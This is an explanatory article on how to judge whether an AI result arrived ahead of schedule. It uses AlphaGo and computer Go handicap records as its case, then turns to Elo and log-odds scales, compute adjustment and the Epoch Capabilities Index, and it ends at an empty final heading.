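# Judging whether an AI result came ahead of schedule: trend lines, compute and the case of computer Go

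## What it means for an AI result to be early

People call a result in artificial intelligence (AI) early, or ahead of schedule, when it arrives sooner than they expected. They then conclude, for example, that progress has sped up or that existing forecasts deserve less trust. The best-known case comes from the board game Go. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a head start. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the program and called the win a feat previously thought to be "at least a decade away".

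Le Roux (2016), in *Game over?*, a press report from the same day, gave the same figure, "about a decade off". When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind applied the figure to that win too, though Lee was a far stronger player than AlphaGo's previous opponent. On its *AlphaGo* page, Google DeepMind still calls the victory over Lee "a decade ahead of its time". Its chief executive repeated the claim on the tenth anniversary, writing in *From games to biology and beyond* that "many experts" had expected the milestone a decade later (Hassabis, 2026).

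Miles Brundage (2016) raised an objection in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published on 8 March 2016, the day before the match with Lee began. He agreed that the win over Fan Hui was impressive, but argued that nobody could tell how big an advance it was without adjusting for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo ran on much more hardware than earlier Go programs, learned from a large collection of human games, and took a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program was built by one or two. He allowed that, on reported performance alone, AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule". He thought it unclear whether it was ahead of a properly adjusted trend, not least because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

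"A decade" and "a few years" look like rival estimates of one quantity. They aren't, because DeepMind and Brundage were measuring from different baselines.

### Three baselines

DeepMind's figure of a decade is the date experts had given minus the date of the result. The problem is the expert dates. Silver and colleagues cite three works for theirs, from 2000, 2002 and 2014, and a remark made in 2000 that Go was at least ten years off would be consistent with a win in 2015. The most recent of the three, Levinovitz's *Wired* article *The Mystery of Go* (2014), quotes Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone. He guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. Taken literally, his guess pointed to 2024, and the win over Fan Hui came about eight and a half years before that. Other experts were less pessimistic. In 2015 the game researcher Michael Bowling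 told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question. A result that is early by this baseline shows that certain people were surprised, which could be because progress sped up or because they had guessed badly.

A second baseline is a trend line, a curve fitted to past results over time and extended to predict later ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) classes this as statistical forecasting, as opposed to judgmental forecasting, which relies on opinion. Its main example is chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a plot of program ratings that began in 1965 and correctly predicted that the world champion would be defeated in 1997. With a trend line, how early a result came can be measured in years, as the time the earlier trend would have needed to produce the new progress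 minus the time that actually passed.

Answering Brundage's objection requires a third baseline, a trend that accounts for the resources behind each result. This means estimating how well the new system would have done on the hardware that earlier systems used (its hardware-adjusted performance), then finding when the trend line reaches that level. Ideally the comparison would also adjust for data and effort, but neither has a unit as convenient as the processor is for hardware.

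An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Programs that play a certain board game are given ratings, with higher ratings for stronger play. In January 2020 the best program is rated 2,000. Programs have gained 100 points a year for a decade, all running on the same model of computer. The human champion is rated 2,700, and experts surveyed that month predict that a program will first reach that rating in January 2032. In January 2022, a new program reaches 2,700.

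The program arrived ten years earlier than the experts predicted and five years earlier than the trend line implied, since a gain of 700 points should have taken seven years and took two. But suppose it ran on 32 of the standard computers, and that each doubling of hardware adds 100 points in this game. Thirty-two computers is five doublings, so hardware accounts for 500 of the points. On a single computer the program would rate 2,200, which was the trend line's value in January 2022, so it is on schedule once its hardware is taken into account.

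A program's methods can also be ahead of schedule when its result is not. A program that reached 2,200 in January 2022 on one thirty-second of a standard computer would be on the ordinary trend line. On a whole computer it would rate 2,700, so its methods would be five years ahead. It would set no striking record, and few people outside the field would hear of it.

The right baseline depends on the question. The unadjusted date is the relevant one for predicting when machines will outplay the champion, because the champion loses no matter how many computers the machine uses. Judging whether researchers have found better methods requires adjusting for compute. Confusing the two baselines leads to mistakes, such as concluding that algorithms jumped ahead by a decade because experts' predictions were wrong by a decade.

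### Where the adjustment came from

In a 2013 survey, before AlphaGo, Katja Grace tried to separate how much better algorithms and faster hardware had each contributed to past progress in several fields. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cites her finding that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. If hardware normally accounts for at least half of progress, a record set with an unusual amount of hardware is hard to compare with earlier records.

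In that paper, Brundage proposed speaking of several states of the art rather than one. The best image-recognition result on an ordinary consumer computer is one state of the art, the best result on the world's largest cluster is another, and each can matter for a different purpose. He makes the same distinction for the amount of training data available and how much hand-tuning a system received. Other things being equal, Brundage counts a given level of performance as more progress when people had to do less to get it. His example is an earlier DeepMind system that learned many different Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each one. He mentions two possible measures of research effort, funding and years of research work weighted by quality. The paper has no such data of its own, so it is better read as a plan for research than as a measurement. It predates the AlphaGo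 announcement, so Brundage did not invent the standard to play down that result.

The paper also gives grounds for an objection to its own method. Brundage lists several ways in which hardware and software progress feed each other, and two of them make their contributions hard to separate. Better software can let a program spread its work over many machines that a cruder program could not use, so some of the gain attributed to hardware in an adjustment is due to software. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner, and that gain is later counted as algorithmic progress. An adjusted figure is still worth having, but it depends on how such gains are divided between hardware and software.

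### Go and the AlphaGo matches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are short, but the number of possible games is enormous. Silver and colleagues give about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a typical length of 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. The search methods that had beaten human champions at chess also depend on judging who is winning partway through a game, which is hard to do in Go.

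The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many continuations of the game and counting how often they end in a win. As results accumulate, the program runs more of its simulations on the promising moves, then plays the one it has explored most. AlphaGo kept this search and added two neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. The policy network proposes plausible moves, so the search has fewer to consider. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which reduces the search's reliance on playing games out to the end.

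AlphaGo's public record against individual human players is short.

| Date | Opponent | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015, London | Fan Hui, European champion | AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016, Seoul | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017, online | Leading professionals | AlphaGo Master | 60–0 |
| 23–27 May 2017, Wuzhen | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | AlphaGo Master | 3–0 |

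The score against Fan Hui covers only the formal games, which by prior agreement decided the match. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan won two. DeepMind kept the match quiet until the January announcement, so outsiders could not react to the result until almost four months later. The version names come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games. Hassabis and Silver had already announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that Wuzhen was AlphaGo's last match event.

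### Ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

Weaker Go players hold kyu ranks, which count down as they improve. After 1 kyu comes amateur 1 dan, and dan ranks count up. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, so Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, was far stronger than an amateur 2 dan. Programs earned amateur ranks by playing people on internet servers such as KGS. In Silver and colleagues' published comparison, the old program GnuGo ranked 5 kyu on KGS, the open-source program Pachi 2 dan, and the two best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, 6 dan.

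Ranks are used to set handicaps. The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each amateur rank between the players. In an anecdote reprinted alongside *The Mystery of Go*, the chess champion Emanuel Lasker, after a year of studying Go, received nine stones against a visiting Japanese mathematician who held only the lowest dan rank. Lasker consulted with a partner on every move, and they still lost badly. In 2014 a computer usually received four stones against a professional. Now the human receives the handicap. In 2026, according to Lantz in *go lives*, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo received two stones against the program KataGo and won two games out of three.

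The other common measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. In most modern Go the expected score is simply the chance of winning, because White receives compensation for moving second that includes a half point (7.5 points in the AlphaGo matches), and this rules out draws. Silver and colleagues print the formula with an exponential in place of the power of ten. A reader who takes that as base *e* will get 64% for a lead of 230 points, where their own figure of 79% requires base 10.

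Anyone judging how early AlphaGo was has to specify the version, because two programs with that name differed widely in strength. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rate the version that beat Fan Hui at 3,144 and the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. By the formula, that 595-point lead means the later program should win about 97 games in 100 against the earlier one.

Elo ratings and handicap stones do not convert at a fixed rate. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank on KGS with about 230 Elo points. But their tournament included copies of three programs that received four handicap stones in every game, which were worth three free moves under the tournament's rules. The stones raised Crazy Stone's rating from 1,929 to 2,526, Zen's from 1,888 to 2,413 and Pachi's from 1,298 to 1,756. Each free move was therefore worth about 199 points for Crazy Stone, 175 for Zen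 and 153 for Pachi, the weakest of the three. Two analysts who convert the same gap from stones into Elo points could disagree by about 30% before fitting a trend.

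## Choosing a scale for progress

Fitting a trend line starts with choosing what to plot. The same results can rise steadily on one scale, speed up on another and flatten out on a third, so the choice of scale partly determines which results look like jumps.

Grace (2013) writes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that as a chess program's speed doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, the number of moves it looks ahead grows logarithmically and its Elo rating grows linearly. Suppose a program's speed doubles every year for ten years. The number of positions it examines per move rises about a thousandfold, and half of that rise comes in the last year. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the positions by about 35, the number of legal moves in a typical chess position, and that takes about five doublings. A program that examined every move would therefore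 gain only two moves of depth in the ten years. Its Elo rating would rise by roughly the same number of points each year. Positions plotted against the date show explosive growth, Elo points plotted against the date form a straight line, and Elo points plotted against positions show steeply diminishing returns.

Grace concludes that when progress slows on one scale, it always speeds up on some other. So a claim that progress has accelerated is incomplete without a scale, and the scale must be relevant to the question. For AlphaGo, the question was how well a program plays compared with people, and analysts have used three scales to answer it.

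### Server ranks, handicaps and program ratings

A rank on the KGS server compares a program directly with human players of known strength, and it is based on many more games than an exhibition match. Grace found broad agreement that KGS ranks were a good measure of the programs of around 2010.

However, the ranks don't account for hardware. Programmers could use any machine they liked and tended to bring better ones to more important tournaments, so a rise of one rank might reflect a better program or a bigger computer. Early programs also seldom played in human tournaments, so for the 1980s and 1990s Grace had to rely on informed guesses, including those of David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go and warned that the early data was poor. Finally, the top grades seem to be closer together than the lower ones, as Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance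 range in Go*, so a program that improved at a constant pace would appear to pass quickly through the professional grades.

Handicap games against professionals provide a longer record, but each one involves a different person and a different number of stones. Nick Wedd, who kept a list of public games between people and Go programs, put them on one graph in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He used these conversion rules:

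- One amateur grade, kyu or dan, equals one handicap stone.
- One professional grade equals a third of a stone.
- A professional 1-dan equals an amateur 6⅓-dan, which puts a professional 9-dan level with an amateur 9-dan.
- A handicap of *n* stones is worth *n* − ½ stones.
- A stone means the same at every level of strength.

By these rules, a program that plays evenly with a professional 9-dan when given four stones is about amateur 5½-dan, because 9 minus 3½ is 5½. A single game gives only a rough limit. Wedd considers it slightly improbable that the program is more than a stone weaker than the converted rank if the human loses, or more than a stone stronger if the human wins. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese inseis (trainee professionals, whom Wedd counts as amateur 6-dan) each gave 11 stones to HandTalk, then the leading program. That handicap converts to a rank of about 6 kyu for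 HandTalk. One insei won and two lost, so the games are mild evidence against any strength below 7 kyu or above 5 kyu.

Wedd acknowledges weaknesses in his data. The hardware ranges from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used in October 2015. The human ranks come from national and online systems that differ considerably, but he adjusts only the Korean ranks. A "leading program" may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of its day. His rule that a stone always represents the same difference in strength is also doubtful, because extra stones were worth more Elo points to the stronger programs in Silver and colleagues' tournament.

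The choice of opponent can matter more than any of this. In 1995, according to Wedd's match list on computer-go.info, HandTalk took a 13-stone handicap against each of three inseis, who had played it only once before, and beat two of them. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5-kyu, gave HandTalk 20 stones and won. Gailly was about ten grades weaker than the inseis and gave seven more stones, so by Wedd's rules his result implies a program 17 stones weaker than theirs do. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament version, but Wedd thinks it more significant that Gailly had spent many games learning to exploit the program's mistakes. Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, so a practised opponent could hide well over a decade of progress. This problem shrank from about 2008, because programs using Monte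 Carlo tree search play partly at random and do not reliably repeat a mistake.

Measuring progress by handicap can also create artificial jumps. The Ing prize, which until 2000 rewarded programs for beating inseis at smaller and smaller handicaps, recorded progress only in steps of two stones, so its results would have looked uneven even if the programs had improved smoothly.

Elo ratings from games between programs avoid these difficulties, because programs can play each other many times on fixed hardware. But a rating measures strength only relative to the other players in the pool. If a new program exploits a mistake that its rivals share, its rating will rise by more than its results against people would justify, for the same reason that Gailly's results made HandTalk look so weak. A clean sweep is also hard to rate, because a score of 5–0 is consistent with both a small lead and a large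 one. A player with a 100-point lead wins five games in a row about 11% of the time, and a player with a 1,000-point lead nearly always does.

The people who run a rating list can also shift it by accident. On the Swedish list of chess programs, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. Grace traced the jump to a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, and a simultaneous move to faster computers for some of the programs. Two other lists, which didn't change hardware, jumped by less at about the same time. The difference was roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list gained. On one of those two other lists, all the top programs lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. The older versions were still available, so the best program can't have become weaker, and Grace suspects that the list's maintainers had changed their method.

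### Scores in percent and in log-odds

Outside games, researchers mostly measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. A percentage separates models only in the middle of its range, because poor and very poor models both score about 0%, and good and excellent ones both score about 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have no room left to improve their scores, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Scores that level off just below 100% are therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed.

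Equal steps in percent also mean different things at different heights. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The log-odds scale takes account of this. If *p* is the share of correct answers, then

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 95% gives 2.94. The step from 50 to 60% is thus worth 0.41, and the step from 90 to 95% is worth 0.75, nearly twice as much for half as many percentage points. Elo ratings already work this way, because the Elo formula turns a rating difference into the log-odds of winning, measured in smaller units. Treating each question as an opponent, the first step is worth 70 Elo points and the second 130.

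The choice of scale changes how early a result looks. Suppose the best score on a test is 50% in January 2020, 60% a year later and 69% in January 2022. Those scores lie almost exactly on a straight line both in percent, at 9.5 points a year, and in log-odds, at 0.40 a year, so they give no reason to prefer either scale. In January 2023 a new model scores 90%. In percent, that is 2.2 years of progress in one year, which puts the model 1.2 years ahead of trend. In log-odds, it is 3.5 years of progress, which puts the model 2.5 years ahead.

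Log-odds become infinite at scores of 0% and 100%, and they change quickly near those limits. On a test of 200 questions, going from 198 correct answers to 199 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than going from 100 to 120 does. Analysts therefore pull extreme scores inward before converting them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), for example, moves any score outside the range from 0.5% to 99.5% to the nearer limit.

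A perfect model may not be able to reach 100% in any case. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. At the other end, guessing on questions with four options yields 25%. Where the guessing rate and the highest attainable score are known, both can be taken out before the conversion to log-odds, as in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026):

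corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest attainable score − guessing rate)

If 5% of the answers in a four-option test's key are wrong, correcting for them turns a measured rise from 90% to 94% into a rise from 93% to 99%. The correction triples the gain in log-odds, from 0.55 to 1.67. An analyst who ignored the faulty answers would see progress slow as models approached 95%, even if they were improving as fast as before.

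### Joining many tests into one scale

Since each test covers only a few years of models, a long trend line needs a way to connect them. Researchers borrow one from educational testing, where item response theory allows comparisons between students who took different exams. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope. In the notation that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the expected score of model *m* on test *b* is

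score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* (C_*m* − D_*b*)), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here C is the model's ability, D the test's difficulty and α the test's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Two models that share no test can still be compared if other models connect their tests.

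A test's slope determines how quickly scores climb as ability rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, using an ability scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI. So a sudden rise on ARC-AGI alone may reflect a modest gain in ability.

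The curve also shows why a test measures less precisely as it saturates. Near the top, a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score, so the usual noise in a score corresponds to a wide range of abilities. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of 50% fixes a model's ability to within about 0.75 points on the same scale, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4. The calculation assumes equal noise at every score, but real scores vary less near 0% and 100%, so the second figure is probably too large.

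The fitted numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. As *BRIDGE* (2026) points out, the values therefore mean nothing until someone ties them to something outside the fit. Epoch AI's scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 are conventions, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able.

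### The Rosetta Stone scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. These scores cover under a fifth of the possible pairings of model and test, even though they kept only models with results on at least four tests. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it does not force ability to rise smoothly over time.

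Ability on this scale rose smoothly. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. Counting only models that set a new record when they came out, Ho and colleagues found a gain of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they repeated the fit on 100 random subsets of the tests, the median gain was 0.54. The abilities also tracked the logarithm of the length of software tasks that models could complete (R² = 0.85). Extending the line gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, but the same method applied in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated ability over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear.

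Measurements on their scale can differ from people's impressions. Many people thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but in a fit that includes older data, the step to GPT-5 is about 1.0 unit and the step to GPT-4 is about 0.6. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, but they warn that there is little data on early models.

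To separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, they assumed that ability depends on training compute *F* in the form

C = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in compute but share algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among record-setting models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. With compute held fixed, ability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, over half of the total.

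The factor of 6 is much less certain than the 0.55 units, because *k* sits in the denominator of an exponent. One Llama family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20. Other reasonable methods spread the estimates further:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from Llama families, record-setting models | 6× | 1–50× |
| *k* from Llama families, models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× |
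| *k* from all models with known compute, record-setting models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar ability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

Ho and colleagues explain that the third method probably gives too low a figure. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fit attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to compute. All of the methods find some progress in algorithms, but using exactly 6 to adjust for compute would imply much more certainty than is justified.

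Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could be used to detect an acceleration. Their method fits two straight lines that meet at a date chosen by the computer, and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulated data with moderate noise and a true doubling of the pace, it detected the acceleration within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. On the real data, the lines met in April 2024 and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just under the threshold. Because false alarms are so common with this method, the result is a reason to look for other evidence but doesn't establish an acceleration by itself.

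Some of the method's limits come from the tests, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning and contain errors that cap the scores. Others come from reducing a model to one number. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test of recognizing places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Splitting a test in two would double its weight without any change in the models. The newest tests probably look harder than they are, since few models have done well on them so far. Tuning models to well-known tests seems to be a smaller problem, since abilities were only 0.12 units higher on tests that AI companies report than on tests they don't, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

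### Are equal distances really equal?

Epoch AI now maintains the method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Gregory Lewis (2026) rejects this in *General capability*. He argues that the distances on the index come from the S-shaped curve that the analyst assumed, and that other curves can fit the same scores.

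Ho and colleagues' own checks support him on this point. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted just as well (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864), so the scores are not enough to tell which is right. Going from 50 to 60% on a test takes twice as large a gain in ability as going from 90 to 95% if the straight line is right, but only about half as large a gain if the S-curve is.

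This matters little for ranking models. *Messier* (2026) used separate data and a simpler equation without slopes, and still ranked models much as Epoch's index does. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad shape of the trend. He worries more that tests change along with the models. Researchers write new tests to tell the latest models apart, and from 2024 many of the new tests covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. He calculates that tests released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. The fit can separate the effect of steeper tests from faster progress in models only if every test follows the same type of curve. Otherwise, part of the acceleration in 2024 could come from the tests. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive".

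In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the acceleration on four scales. The acceleration appeared on the index, a scale of task length and a combination of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also notes that the data includes only about a year of models from before reasoning models. Lewis thinks the result also fits his account, since WeirdML is a single test with a gentle slope and its mix of tasks did not shift towards reasoning. A fixed set of coding and mathematics tasks with equal slopes throughout would help to decide between the two explanations, because progress on it should speed up if Epoch AI is right and stay steady if the tests caused the change.

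## Fitting a trend and predicting a date

Once a scale is chosen, predicting a date from past results takes five steps: build a record series, decide which years to use, pick a type of curve, estimate its slope, and solve for the date when the curve reaches the milestone. Each step involves a choice. For Go before AlphaGo, these choices matter so much that sensible analysts using the same list of games could have predicted that a program's first win over a top professional in an even game would come in March 2013, in September 2019 or never. It came on 9 March 2016, when AlphaGo won its opening game against Lee Sedol, a professional 9-dan.

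### Building the record series

A record series keeps the best result achieved up to each date and drops the weaker ones. Handicap games against 9-dans suit Go well, because the opponents are roughly equal in strength. Wedd's match list on computer-go.info includes these:

| Date | Game | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | MoGo against Chou Chun-hsun | 7 stones | Won 1 of 4 |
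| May 2011 | Pachi against Chou Chun-hsun | 7 stones | Won |
| December 2011 | Zen against Meiko Tei | 6 stones | Won |
| March 2012 | Zen against Takemiya Masaki | 5 stones, then 4 | Won both |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone and Zen against Ishida Yoshio | 4 stones | One win, one loss |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone and Zen against Yoda Norimoto | 4 stones | One win, one loss |
| March 2015 | DolBaram against Cho Chikun | 4 stones | Won |
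| March 2015 | Crazy Stone against Cho Chikun | 3 stones | Lost |

Even this short table depends on judgement calls. MoGo's 2009 win was the first at seven stones, so on a strict reading the record dates from then. But MoGo lost its other three games, and programs lost at least six more seven-stone games to 9-dans before Pachi won one. The date of a first win depends partly on luck, and the more games people play, the sooner a lucky win turns up. An analyst could instead count a handicap only once programs win at least half of their games at an event, which would move the seven-stone record to May 2011, when Pachi beat Chou and another program lost to him. The six-stone date is also uncertain. In June 2011 programs won two of eight six-stone games against four professionals, one of them a 9-dan, but the list does not show which professionals lost.

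A trend line also needs a rule for which board sizes to count. IEEE Spectrum (2014) describes a 2009 match in which a program beat a world-class player with no handicap on a 9-by-9 board. An analyst who mixed board sizes would have concluded that computers had caught up more than six years before they did on the full-size board.

The choice of years should have a reason independent of the results. For Go, starting in 2006 is defensible. Wedd notes on computer-go.info that from about 2000 until then, faster processors had done little for Go programs, because the programs had no good way to use them. The new tree search of 2006 could use extra processing power to play better and could spread its work over many machines. There is no comparable reason to start in May 2011, and doing so happens to select the steepest stretch in the table.

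### Choosing a curve

By Wedd's conversion rules, which take half a stone off each handicap, programs were 6½ stones short of a 9-dan in May 2011 and 3½ short in March 2012. Call the shortfall *y* and the date *t*. A straight line assumes that programs gain the same number of stones every year:

*y* = *a* + *bt*, which reaches zero at *t* = −*a*/*b*

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope, which is negative while programs are catching up.

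An exponential, *y* = *A*e^(*gt*), is a common choice in technology forecasting. It assumes a constant percentage change each year, and plotting the logarithm of *y* turns it into a straight line. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage cites a finding that a simple exponential describes progress in a wide range of technologies surprisingly well, though he adds that choosing the right metric is not always easy. An exponential doesn't suit Go handicaps. Between May 2011 and March 2012, programs' shortfall against the best humans fell from 6½ stones to 3½, which on an exponential means halving about once a year. The curve then reaches half a stone in December 2014 and never reaches zero, but programs can match the best humans and go on to become stronger. Since playing strength rises roughly in a straight line as computing speed grows exponentially, the handicap scale already allows for exponential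 growth, and a straight line is the more natural choice.

The third option is an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. It is hard to know where that ceiling is. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a discussion on a Go forum, one player recalled that many Go players had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall. By March 2015, an S-curve that levelled off 3½ stones short of a 9-dan would have passed close to every record since May 2011, much closer than any straight line. It would also have predicted that programs would never win an even game. A curve with a ceiling will always fit a plateau well, so the good fit is no evidence that the plateau is permanent.

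### Estimating the slope

The simplest slope is the average rate between the first and last points:

*b* = (*y*_last − *y*_first) / (*t*_last − *t*_first)

The alternative is least squares, which finds the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible. With *t̄* and *ȳ* for the average date and the average shortfall,

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

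The average rate depends only on the first and last points in the series. A plateau in the middle therefore doesn't change it, but one at the end lowers it a little more each year. If either point is a fluke, the slope will be misleading. Least squares uses every point, so it depends less on those two, although the points furthest from the average date still affect the slope most.

The effect of a plateau on a least-squares line depends on how the analyst enters the data. A list of only new records has no entry after March 2012, so a line fitted to it does not reflect the three years without improvement. Entering the standing record again each March includes those years and flattens the line. Neither practice is wrong, but the first estimates how fast programs improve when they are improving, and the second how fast they improve over time, including stalls. Only the second estimate is much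 use for predicting a date.

### What the handicap games predicted

Applying the two methods to the games above gives these dates for an even game with a 9-dan. The last two rows use the long-run rate of one stone a year that Grace estimated in 2013.

| Data | Method | Stones gained per year | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from May 2011 to March 2012 | Average rate | 3.4 | March 2013 |
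| Records from May 2011 to March 2012 | Least squares | 3.2 | June 2013 |
| Records from February 2009 to March 2012 | Average rate | 1.0 | October 2015 |
| Records from February 2009 to March 2012 | Least squares | 0.7 | March 2018 |
| Standing record, March 2012 to March 2015 | Either | 0 | Never |
| May 2011 to March 2015, plateau included | Average rate | 0.8 | September 2019 |
| May 2011 to March 2015, plateau included | Least squares | 0.7 | July 2019 |
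| Grace's rate, starting from March 2012 | – | 1.0 | September 2015 |
| Grace's rate, starting from March 2015 | – | 1.0 | September 2018 |

Counting MoGo's win instead of Pachi's as the seven-stone record delays the predicted date by about two and a half years with one method and almost five with the other. The two methods give nearly the same date when the series starts in 2011. When it starts in 2009, their dates differ by more than two years, because the average rate projects from Zen's actual result in March 2012, while the least-squares line is almost a stone behind that result.

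Three points are too few to estimate a slope precisely. For the least-squares line from 2011 to 2012, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of almost 20 stones a year to a loss of 13. The predicted date, October 2015, is the month AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, but this agreement is weak evidence for trend lines because the prediction rests on one win in four games at one end and Zen's good results on a single day at the other.

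The plateau seems to have been real. Zen won four-stone games against both Takemiya and Chou in 2012, but from 2013 to 2015 programs won only three of six against 9-dans. Handicaps come in whole stones, though, so they could hide some progress. Suppose that programs were exactly 3½ stones short in March 2012 and just over 2½ short in March 2015, not quite close enough to win with three stones. They would have been gaining a third of a stone a year, and the predicted date would change from "never" to September 2022. Programs other than AlphaGo did not progress from four stones to three until 23 March 2016, when Zen beat the 9-dan Kobayashi Koichi with a three-stone handicap.

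Ratings from games between Go programs might have shown whether there was hidden progress, but CGOS, the main server for such games, was down from 2012 to 2015. In *CGOS max rating graph* (2020), the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita plotted the highest ratings on the server. They climbed slowly from 2006 to 2012 and made a big jump on the full board in 2016. Some of that jump may therefore be progress made while the server was down.

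The predicted date depends as much on the milestone as on the slope of the trend line. Under Wedd's rules, Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan, was equal to an amateur of about 6⅔ dan, and the best programs of March 2015 were equal to an amateur of 5½ dan. If the programs had improved by one stone a year, they would have drawn level with him in May 2016, more than two years before they drew level with a 9-dan. Two analysts can therefore agree on everything else and still give very different dates if one predicts a win against a professional and the other predicts a win against the champion.

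### One stone a year

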